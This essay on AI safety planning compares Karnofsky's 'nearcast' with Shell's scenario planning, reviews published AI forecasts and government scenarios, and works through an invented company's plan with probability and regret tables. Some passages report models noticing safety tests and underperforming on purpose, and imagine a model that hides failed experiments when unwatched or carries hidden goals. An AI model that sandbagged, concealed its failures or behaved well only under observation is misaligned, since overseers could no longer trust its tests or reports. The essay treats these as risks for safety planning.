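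Researchers have also begun to weaken Karnofsky's assumption that people can say little about what happens inside a model. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features from the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to occur with a recognisable concept, such as a famous bridge. Magma would need to know whether its AI was planning to deceive anyone, and it could not learn that from a list of concepts. But a planner writing today could reasonably expect Magma's staff to have better tools than Karnofsky gave them.

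The world has become more like the nearcast in one respect. Karnofsky, following Cotra, worried about an AI that behaves well only while people are watching, which was mostly a theoretical concern in 2022. Models now sometimes write during safety tests that they may be being tested. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that suspects a test may still behave honestly in it, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Magma's plan relied on tests, so this change makes it harder to carry out, even though Karnofsky had anticipated the danger.

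The economy has stayed well within his limit. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI made some workers more productive but that its effects were not yet visible in economy-wide statistics.

Governments do more about AI than they did in 2022. The UK AI Security Institute, which did not exist then, now tests some models before companies release them, a small part of what Karnofsky wanted from his imaginary monitoring body, the IAIA. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional examinations, and that tests meant to stay difficult for years have become too easy for it, but that no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. Karnofsky's assumption that governments would change little has therefore been fairly accurate so far.

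The second premise is right about some features and wrong about others, including the delay, which is the feature Magma needs most. Four years of fairly stable government are also limited evidence about the final year before transformative AI, when politicians would have much more reason to act.

### Whether starting from the present leads planners astray

Karnofsky called a nearcast a "jumping-off point". He wanted planners to start with a familiar world and then ask how the real one would differ, so the nearcast is a deliberate anchor. The risk is that people move too little from the starting point, or not at all. Karnofsky promised a piece on how reality might differ, but he may never have written it.

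The laboratory experiments on anchoring only weakly support the third premise. They mostly involve estimating numbers, such as the length of a river, which is quite different from a planner imagining how a government would respond to powerful AI.

Forecasts of AI itself are somewhat better evidence. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over the previous five years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Forecasters who use all their evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests they stayed too close to their old expectations.

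It does not prove this, because a few large surprises could have moved everyone at once. Some forecasters have also moved the other way. Late in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, changed his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. All these forecasts concern when powerful AI will arrive, so they do not show whether people are too slow to imagine changes in the world around it.

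A defender of nearcasting can reply that planners should repeat the exercise, so that the anchor moves with the present. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in 2030, that the world changes at a steady pace until then, and that planners always allow for only half the remaining change. A nearcast made in 2022 would miss four years' worth of change, one made in 2026 would miss two years' worth, and one made in 2029 would miss six months' worth. The nearcasts would become more accurate because less change remained, even though the planners were no better at adjusting for it.

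Something close to the repeated exercise Karnofsky had in mind has already happened, although the plans came from different people with different views. In 2022 Karnofsky gave Magma up to two years to wait. In 2025 Hobbhahn allowed at most three months, and Clymer assumed that rivals would not slow down even if his version of Magma did. The newer plans fit the close race of 2026 much better than Karnofsky's did.

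The reply works less well for preparations that take years. Shell's managers could revise their forecast at any time, but they could not reverse the decision to build a refinery once it was built. In the example, people negotiating a four-year treaty would have to start in 2026, with a picture that missed two years of change. Training safety researchers or building secure data centres can also take years. If the world changes faster as transformative AI approaches, even a recent nearcast could miss a lot, because much of the change would come after it. Planners can therefore rely on repeated nearcasts for decisions they can make late, such as how to test a particular model, but need something more for decisions they must make early.

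### Whether the planners have alternatives

The fourth premise is false if it means that nobody has imagined a different future, because many people have written scenarios about AI. CFG's *The future of AI* has five, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. GO-Science, the British government's science office, worked with the AI Security Institute on another set, *AI Scenarios 2030*.

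The claim that AI safety plans repeat the official future is closer to the truth for individual plans. Scenarios published by a government can expose a weakness in Magma's plan only if someone works through the plan in each one. Karnofsky's two success stories both depend on good choices by a leading company and a monitoring body. Shah and colleagues say a switch to a different kind of AI could threaten their strategy, but they don't describe what they would do then. According to Convergence Analysis, Anthropic has considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases, but these differ in how hard it is to make AI safe, not in what rivals or governments are like.

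The plans partly make up for each other's gaps. Hobbhahn assumed little help from governments, while Plan A has an American government with unusual foresight. A company could compare its options in both scenarios, but it would have to make the comparison itself because neither plan was written to test the other.

A set of scenarios can also contain an assumption that nobody questions. GO-Science hopes that departments will use its scenarios as a "shared baseline for cross-government thinking", and its foreword states that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030. That is probably right, but if every department plans from the same set, officials may stop questioning what the scenarios have in common. Shell had four scenarios in 1971, but this did not help anyone notice that all four assumed the trouble would come with the 1975 renegotiation.

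### Is a stated assumption still an official future?

The best defence of AI safety planners is that they know what they are assuming. Shell's managers rarely stated their belief that producer countries would keep pumping oil, and nobody had asked them to defend it. Karnofsky told his readers that his scenario assumed a fast takeoff and that this was a key way reality would probably differ from it. A nearcast therefore shares much of an official future's content, since both describe a world that stays as it is, but the planners don't take that world for granted.

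The defence is even stronger for DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues list five core assumptions and, for each, summarise the evidence and explain what it means for their approach. Two are about change: that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable people, and that it could speed up research by automating it. A third is that nobody knows how long this will take. Shell's six-year plans had nothing comparable. But none of the five is about what rivals or governments will do, because the plan leaves governance out.

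To examine an assumption, a planner has to state it, ask what could make it false, and compare the plan against at least one alternative. Karnofsky considered alternatives for the speed of takeoff in his two success stories, but he examined Magma's ability to delay much less. He offered two possible reasons Magma could delay, a long lead or cautious rivals, but did not work out what it should do if it had neither. The assumption that Magma can delay comes closest to an official future, because the original plan depends on it and includes no alternative, and recent evidence counts against it. Karnofsky did state it openly, which allowed Lifland and Siegmann to suggest agreements between companies and allowed later planners to drop the assumption.

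People can forget that an assumption was only a stipulation, just as a finance department can forget why it chose $70 for the price of oil. A grant-maker might fund a project because it would help Magma, and the people running the project three years later might never have read the original caveats. Clymer's use of Magma is more encouraging. He kept the company but changed how much time it had, so he evidently remembered that it was invented.

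### Short timelines and familiar worlds

Karnofsky's other defence was that the world is most likely to resemble today's if transformative AI arrives soon, which is also when planners would have the least time to react. This argument has become more persuasive as forecast arrival dates have moved closer. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. Few countries will rewrite their constitutions in that time, and most of today's ministers and judges will work under roughly the same laws throughout.

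But some things can change a lot in a short time. The strategy video game *Slay the Spire* was at first almost too hard for the best AI models, but within six months they were winning more than nine runs in ten on its basic setting, according to Mantell and Stewart. The order of the leading companies can also change within weeks. A planner could reasonably assume that Parliament will still exist in 2029, but would be unwise to assume that the same company will still be ahead. Planners miss this difference if they treat "the world" as one thing that is either similar or different. They could instead decide how long to rely on each assumption, and check the ones about rivals every few months.

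It also matters whether AI "arrives" when it gains certain abilities or when it has certain effects. In the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the date for machines that outperform people at every task. The gap is hard to take literally, because Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. But it suggests that many researchers expect very capable AI to exist for a long time before it takes over most work. If they are right, the AI that Bowman and Shah and colleagues plan for could easily arrive in a familiar economy. They may be wrong to expect such a long gap, but a planner who defines arrival by an AI's abilities still has a better case for assuming a familiar world than one who defines it by the AI's effects.

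Even if planners are right to plan for a familiar world first, that is not a reason to ignore the others. Karnofsky's argument is about where an extra month of work would do the most good. As more people plan for the early case, another month of work on it becomes less valuable, and at some point a month spent on a world in which AI arrives later or governments are in charge would do more good.

### Wack's own use of the familiar

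Defenders of nearcasting could also appeal to Wack, who wanted a surprise-free scenario in every set so that managers would not reject the exercise. He judged studies of the future by whether they led people to act. He thought studies warning of an economic disruption were even less efficient at producing action than a vacuum cleaner is at cleaning, which by his estimate uses only about 40 per cent of the machine's energy.

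By that standard a nearcast has an advantage. The engineers and executives of an AI company can recognise Magma's world and start preparing for it immediately, whereas they might find a story about the politics of 2045 more thoughtful but do nothing about it. Wack wrote that good scenarios form a bridge between managers' concerns and the world outside, and managers will act on a scenario only if it starts from something they recognise.

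Wack's practice supports using a nearcast as one scenario among several, but gives less support to using it alone. Shell's planners always presented the familiar future alongside others, and by 1973 they had made the disruption their surprise-free scenario. An AI company that fully followed Wack's example would treat some upheaval in its surroundings, such as a government taking control of its research, as its expected future. That expectation could be wrong, but the company would at least have to explain why it was planning for something else.

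### The reverse charge

A critic could also accuse safety researchers of expecting too much change, and say that imminent and sudden AI is the field's own official future. An official future can predict a break with the present, as the American health companies showed. The two charges are compatible, because in the nearcast the world hardly changes for a while and then changes almost completely, and a critic could object to either part.

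*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes an early, related criticism when it warns against assuming that AI can transform society radically only if it resembles human intelligence. The paper treats narrow assumptions as especially dangerous when the effects may be irreversible. It criticizes a fixed idea of what kind of AI will matter, but people can be just as attached to an idea of when and how suddenly it will come. Forethought similarly questions concentrating on a future with little change before extremely advanced AI.

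The charge has some force. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Most influential models come from a single team or individual, and few outsiders have tried to reproduce them. Sarma and colleagues still treat the agreement between surveys, markets and models as a real signal because they consider the methods independent. The methods are probably less independent than they assume, since someone who trades on a prediction market may well have read the same forecasts as the researchers who answer the survey.

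AI forecasts also have a poor record. An analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Convergence Analysis describes a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress in which the combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance, though another analysis of different AI questions gave more favorable results. This record is a reason to consider more than one date for powerful AI, but it isn't evidence that powerful AI is far away.

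Expecting AI soon may help bring it about, because optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which can speed up development. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The whole industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Shell's official future could not fulfil itself in this way, because its managers' beliefs could not make Saudi Arabia want to sell more oil. If AI companies believe in short timelines and spend accordingly, the belief may prove correct even if nobody examined it properly beforehand.

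If transformative AI does not arrive until 2050, the harm done by expecting it sooner will depend on what people did because of that belief. Sarma and colleagues argue that early spending on testing, monitoring and technical expertise would still have been useful. But hasty regulation could burden small companies more than large ones, and researchers working on speculative dangers would not have been working on present ones. They add that fear of catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of precaution. Clymer's advice to hurry until AI has tripled the speed of research would also look much worse in that case, because Magma would have made the race faster for little benefit.

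The reverse charge goes too far as an account of the whole field. Safety researchers argue about timelines constantly, so the alternatives are hard to miss. Convergence Analysis describes another tournament, in which experts and forecasters with strong records debated the risk of extinction from AI for months, but their views did not converge. Shah and colleagues made uncertainty about the timeline one of their core assumptions. Karnofsky expected the real takeoff to be slower than the one in his story, and Hobbhahn wanted people to have a plan for his timetable even if they thought it unlikely. Kokotajlo changed his date, which someone defending an unexamined belief would be unlikely to do. The pace of progress in 2026 is also evidence that short timelines deserve attention, whatever social pressures led people to take them seriously.

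An official future needs decision makers and a plan that rests on it. Safety researchers as a group have no board or common budget, but an AI company has both. Suppose a company has hired, spent and set its safety team's priorities on the expectation that AI will automate its research within three years, and nobody there has worked out what the team should do if it takes fifteen. Then imminent AI is that company's official future, as steady growth was Shell's, even if its leaders know that other people expect transformative AI much later.

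## Building alternatives to an AI safety plan's assumed world

A company in that position could start from existing accounts of how AI might develop. Forecasters, academics, the British government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have all published such accounts since April 2025. Few were designed to test a particular company's plan, so before borrowing one, a planner should check which of the plan's assumptions it would challenge and what new assumptions it might introduce.

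### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story. The group started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and scrapped many versions before reaching one they found plausible. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research, with rivals three to nine months behind. By early 2026 the AI is helping OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster, and in mid-2026 China starts to nationalise its AI research. The group first wrote an ending in which the race continues, then added a more hopeful one "starting from roughly the same premises".

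Building a scenario forward in six-month steps is a reasonable defence against status-quo anchoring, even though it starts from the present. At each step, the writer has to ask how each new AI changed research, security and politics before moving on, so the changes build on each other. A writer who tries to picture 2028 directly may just add better AI to today's world.

The two endings are less useful as alternatives because both assume that AI has begun to speed up research and that rivals are close behind. A company can use them to see how much its choices matter under those conditions, but not to work out what to do if neither holds.

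Kokotajlo's median estimate was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, though many readers took its title as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median as 2028 at that time, the end of 2029 by August 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

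In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that AI had progressed at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the scenario. They also listed mistakes. The scenario had China merging its AI projects, which did not seem to have happened. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although they suspected they had chosen a poor measure of it.

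Kokotajlo checks whether events are roughly following the story and, if so, speeds it up or slows it down. People who publish their errors are examining their expectations, but a forecaster could revise the date many times in this way without changing the story. Shell's managers could similarly have moved their growth forecast by a year or two without asking what the producers wanted.

The errors were mostly about society, which fits an earlier pattern. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI's abilities in 2026 "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has accepted. Two scenarios by one author are not much evidence, but if forecasters are better at predicting technology than politics, AI safety plans are least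 reliable where they discuss governments.

The August update also states that its dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. This makes the forecast easier to interpret, but a company that copies these dates into its plan also adopts the assumption about governments.

The same group was meanwhile trying to make that assumption false. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A in full, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, uses "status quo" to mean an upheaval. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo", in which the critical development takes about a year instead of a decade.

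A company could test its plan against both AI 2027, in which governments race, and Plan A, in which they cooperate. A commenter on Plan A pointed out that the American government might instead take over the AI companies, which neither scenario covers.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. They argue that a new method has little effect until people have turned it into products, learned to use them and reorganised their work. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

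Mistakes slow things down further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little help in detecting cases that doctors haven't yet noticed.

They also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. GO-Science reports that ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, but user counts don't measure how many hours people use it for work.

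Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the danger from AI comes when people put it to use, so hospitals, employers and regulators would have many chances to prevent harm. They therefore challenge the idea that one company's release decision will settle everything. A company that took this view seriously would spend less effort preparing for a single decisive month and more on working with its customers for years.

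Of these futures, theirs looks the most like the present. Asked in 2025 what 2027 would be like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures. They have clearly examined their view, but a company that adopted it without considering the arguments for it could end up with a very traditional official future.

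Such a company would also need to know what evidence should change its mind. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in AI's abilities should not make anyone more sceptical of their position, because they never claimed that those abilities would stop improving. The company would instead have to watch how quickly organisations hand important work to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", which is a good reason to plan for a different future as well.

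### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, some authors from each camp attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future but found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement published in Asterisk that November, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both camps thought AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They also thought this would probably not happen before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would "probably still look basically like it does today".

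The opponents agreed for quite different reasons, so their agreement may be less reassuring to a planner than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect strong AGI any time soon. AI 2027 agreed "only barely", and the three who signed had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both camps would support a company that planned for a familiar world in 2029, but they would give it opposite advice about 2032.

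Both camps also expected that AI would not work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. GO-Science, citing figures from the research group METR, reports that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024. This does not refute the shared expectation, because software tasks are tidier than most work and half of the attempts failed, but it shows why a company should check an assumption even when both sides of a debate accept it.

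The policies both camps agreed on may be more useful than the forecast. Both want outside audits of AI companies, more technical experts in government, and monitoring for any company that secretly uses AI to improve AI very quickly. They also agree that tests often miss misalignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. A company could adopt most of these measures without deciding which camp is right.

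### Spreading work across arrival dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should take the whole range of possible dates for transformative AI seriously instead of choosing between early and late ones. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years after he wrote. Even Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030, had an 80 per cent range from 2027 to after 2050.

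Ord agrees with Karnofsky that the world will look most familiar if transformative AI comes soon, then considers how it might differ if AI comes later. By 2035, different companies might lead the field, perhaps after a financial crash, and they might use quite different methods. China might make its own advanced chips. Unemployment could be above 10 per cent, and voters might support laws that no politician would propose today. Ord therefore recommends relying less on the details of the present world and being more open to ideas that would not work today.

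This also changes which projects are worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving first. That risk reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. But safety work may be worth more now, while few people do it, so slow projects are not automatically better. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may prepare too little for a late one.

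A company that followed this advice would find it hard to keep a single official future. To turn a range of dates into scenarios, it would still need to work out what rivals and governments might do at each date.

### Scenarios from governments

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The experts they consulted mostly expected one of the middle two, but Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of the four. Their evidence stops in October 2025 and AI has improved since then, so anyone using the stall scenario today should assume that AI stalls at a higher level of capability than the paper describes.

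These scenarios differ mainly in what AI can do, so they would test a plan that depends on AI improving at a particular speed much better than one that depends on rivals being patient.

GO-Science's five scenarios cover more of the surrounding world, and an AI company could learn a lot by working through its plan in two of them. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows but many companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so one company's decision to hold back a model would achieve little. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029, developers neglect safety as they race, and the AI has hidden goals that it picked up in training.

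The GO-Science scenarios don't cover a stall in AI progress, since even their lowest level of ability is well above that of today's AI. They also leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference they make. That suits a department, but a company that used the scenarios unchanged would never have to consider a more active British government.

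The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank behind the five scenarios that run from an AI winter to an intelligence explosion, drew directly on Shell's energy scenarios for 2025. It was interested in how shortages and supply problems can speed up or hold back a new technology.

### A worked example: the plan's assumptions

These scenarios can't replace examining a company's own plan. The following example applies Shell's steps to an invented company with invented numbers. The company expects to build transformative AI in 2029. Its staff will test the new model for dangerous behaviour. If they find any, they will hold the model back for six months, retrain it and test it again before releasing it.

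Staff could collect the plan's assumptions from interviews and documents, as Fazer and Unum did. Suppose they find seven:

- Transformative AI will arrive in 2029.
- Developers will still train AI roughly as they do now.
- Investors will keep paying.
- Nobody will steal the model.
- The company can afford a six-month delay.
- Tests will reveal bad behaviour.
- Governments will stay in their present role, testing some models without controlling development.

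Staff then change each assumption and ask whether they would still follow the plan. New training methods would require new tests, but the company could keep the same procedure. With less money, it would work more slowly. A theft would matter because someone else could release the model during the delay, so staff can treat it as one way the company could become unable to keep delaying. They set the date aside for now.

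The remaining assumptions concern delay, testing and governments. If the company cannot delay a release, it has no time to fix the problems it finds. If its tests miss bad behaviour, it will release a dangerous model believing it is safe. If a government takes charge, the company may not make the decisions.

Staff should write down how likely each of the three assumptions is before writing any scenarios, because vivid scenarios tend to raise people's estimates. For example, they might give a 60 per cent chance that the delay is feasible, a 50 per cent chance that the tests work, and a 50 per cent chance that governments keep their present role.

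### The world in which the plan works

The next step is a challenge scenario like Shell's "three-miracles" story, in which all three assumptions have to hold:

In March 2029 the company finishes a model that can do the work of its best researchers. Tests show that the model hides failed experiments when it expects nobody to check, so the company announces a six-month delay. Two rivals that are weeks from finishing similar models decide to wait too, although whichever released first could take most of the market. Nobody steals the model, and no freely available one catches up. The American and Chinese governments learn that a private company has an AI that could transform their economies and armed forces, and that the AI has been hiding things from its makers. They only ask for the test results. In September the retrained model passes every test because it has stopped hiding its failures,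 not because it has learned to recognise a test.

Nothing in this story is impossible, but several people have to act against their apparent interests. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, recommends checking for this by writing a scenario in which a policy succeeds, then asking whether everyone in it has already done whatever serves them best. In one of its examples, OpenBrain has an AI that it does not fully trust and a Chinese rival two months behind. A six-month delay would give up OpenBrain's lead, so the company would find it very hard to accept.

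Writing the story can also improve the plan. While working on Plan A, the AI Futures Project wanted America and China to agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so it added an earlier crash programme to develop it. The invented company might similarly decide to negotiate with its two rivals in 2027, when none of them has a finished model to hold back.

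If the three assumptions are independent, the chance that they all hold is:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

The world the plan was designed for would then have a 15 per cent chance of occurring. If the assumptions are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. It cannot be higher than 50 per cent because all three assumptions cannot hold more often than the least likely of them does. It can be as low as 0 because their chances of failure are 40, 50 and 50 per cent, which add up to more than 100, so at least one could fail in every possible future.

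The story suggests how the lower figure could come about. If governments stepped in whenever tests revealed something alarming, and only then, the assumptions that tests work and that governments stay out could never both hold. But the assumptions could instead tend to hold together. If AI advanced slowly and few companies were close to the lead, the company could wait more easily, and governments would have less reason to interfere.

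A result of 15 per cent does not mean an 85 per cent chance of disaster, because the company might cope when an assumption fails, or a government might do a better job. For a fair comparison, staff should also list the conditions that the alternatives depend on, including those for a government takeover.

The arithmetic is more useful for deciding what to fix. Suppose the company could limit what its AI can do, so that the AI would be safe even if the tests missed something. The plan would no longer depend on the tests, and its chance would double from 15 to 30 per cent if the other two assumptions were independent. A firm agreement with rivals to wait would raise it to only 25 per cent.

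Whether such limits would work is one of the main disagreements between the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this does not look very hard. AI 2027 suggests that this may work for weaker systems but predicts that it will fail as AI becomes superhuman. The company could use limits on its early models under either view, but it should not count on them for its most powerful model unless Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

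### If transformative AI comes late

The company can then test its assumed date of 2029 by asking, as in Shell's phantom scenarios, how much it would regret its plan if transformative AI came 5 years late, in 2034, or 15 years late, in 2044.

The company's main choice is what its safety researchers should work on. They could all prepare for 2029 by testing current models and rehearsing the delay. They could all do long-term work, such as basic research and training new researchers, which would achieve little by 2029. Or half could do each. The table gives the regret for each choice, which is how far it falls short of the best choice for a given date. For example, if long-term work is the best choice for 2034 and would be worth 9 points then, while preparing for 2029 would be worth 5, the regret from having only prepared for 2029 is 4.

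| What the researchers do | AI arrives in 2029 | AI arrives in 2034 | AI arrives in 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prepare for 2029 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Half do each | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All do long-term work | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Preparing only for 2029 is a small mistake if AI arrives 5 years late, because some of the tests would still be useful. It is a much larger one if AI arrives 15 years late, because by then the methods may have changed completely and the company would have trained few new researchers. Splitting the staff is not the best choice for any single date, but its worst regret is 4, compared with 9 or 10 for the other options.

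The company could also weight the regrets by how likely it thinks each date is. If 2034 and 2044 are equally likely, preparing only for 2029 has the lowest average regret when the chance of 2029 is above 60 per cent. Long-term work alone is best when that chance is below about 30 per cent, and a split is best in between. Different invented regrets would move these thresholds, but colleagues who disagree about the date could still use the table to check whether their disagreement affects the decision.

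Ord worries that people who warn of imminent change will lose their influence if it does not come, a regret that a staffing table would not show. If the company told ministers to expect an upheaval in 2029 and none came, they might not listen when it repeated the warning in 2034.

Wack's team at Shell had ruled out a long delay, but in AI a long delay is a serious possibility. Kokotajlo's own forecast gave a 24 per cent chance to dates after January 2037, when the next two American presidential terms end, and Ord's median is a year later. The company should therefore treat 2034 and 2044 as full scenarios and estimate its three assumptions again for each, since by 2044 it might not be one of the leading companies.

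### Where the oil analogy weakens

Wack's team had better numbers than an AI company has. They could look up a country's oil reserves, and Shell's explorers had long experience estimating their chances of finding more. Nobody has comparable experience estimating whether tests will expose a deceptive AI, so the 50 per cent in the example could easily have been 20 or 80.

AI's current effects are hard to measure, whereas Shell's planners knew roughly how much oil Saudi Arabia was selling when they argued about how much it would sell. To forecast when AI will automate programming, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead needed to know how much it already speeds programmers up. A METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average estimate of 4 times. METR thought its own figure was too low, because programmers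 who found AI useful were less willing to join the study, and the employees probably overestimated. Kokotajlo settled on 2 times.

Wack could also work out how much oil each producer would want to sell. An AI company can study its rivals in much the same way, since they want customers and investors. It is harder to predict what a government would want from a technology that does not exist yet. The AI itself is even harder to predict, because a model with concealed goals could give the same reassuring answers as an honest one.

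The hardest part is deciding what is predetermined. The closest equivalent in AI to Wack's rain on the upper Ganges may be the chips and data centres that companies have already paid for. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that the link between more computing power and better AI is a pattern in past data and might not continue. Even if it does, people disagree about what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will take decades to absorb the new abilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve.

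An AI company therefore has less reason than Shell did to take Wack's final step of 1973, which was to treat one particular disruption as the expected future. The company can still use the "three-miracles" method to see that its plan is fragile, without knowing whether a rival, a failed test or a government will disrupt the plan first.
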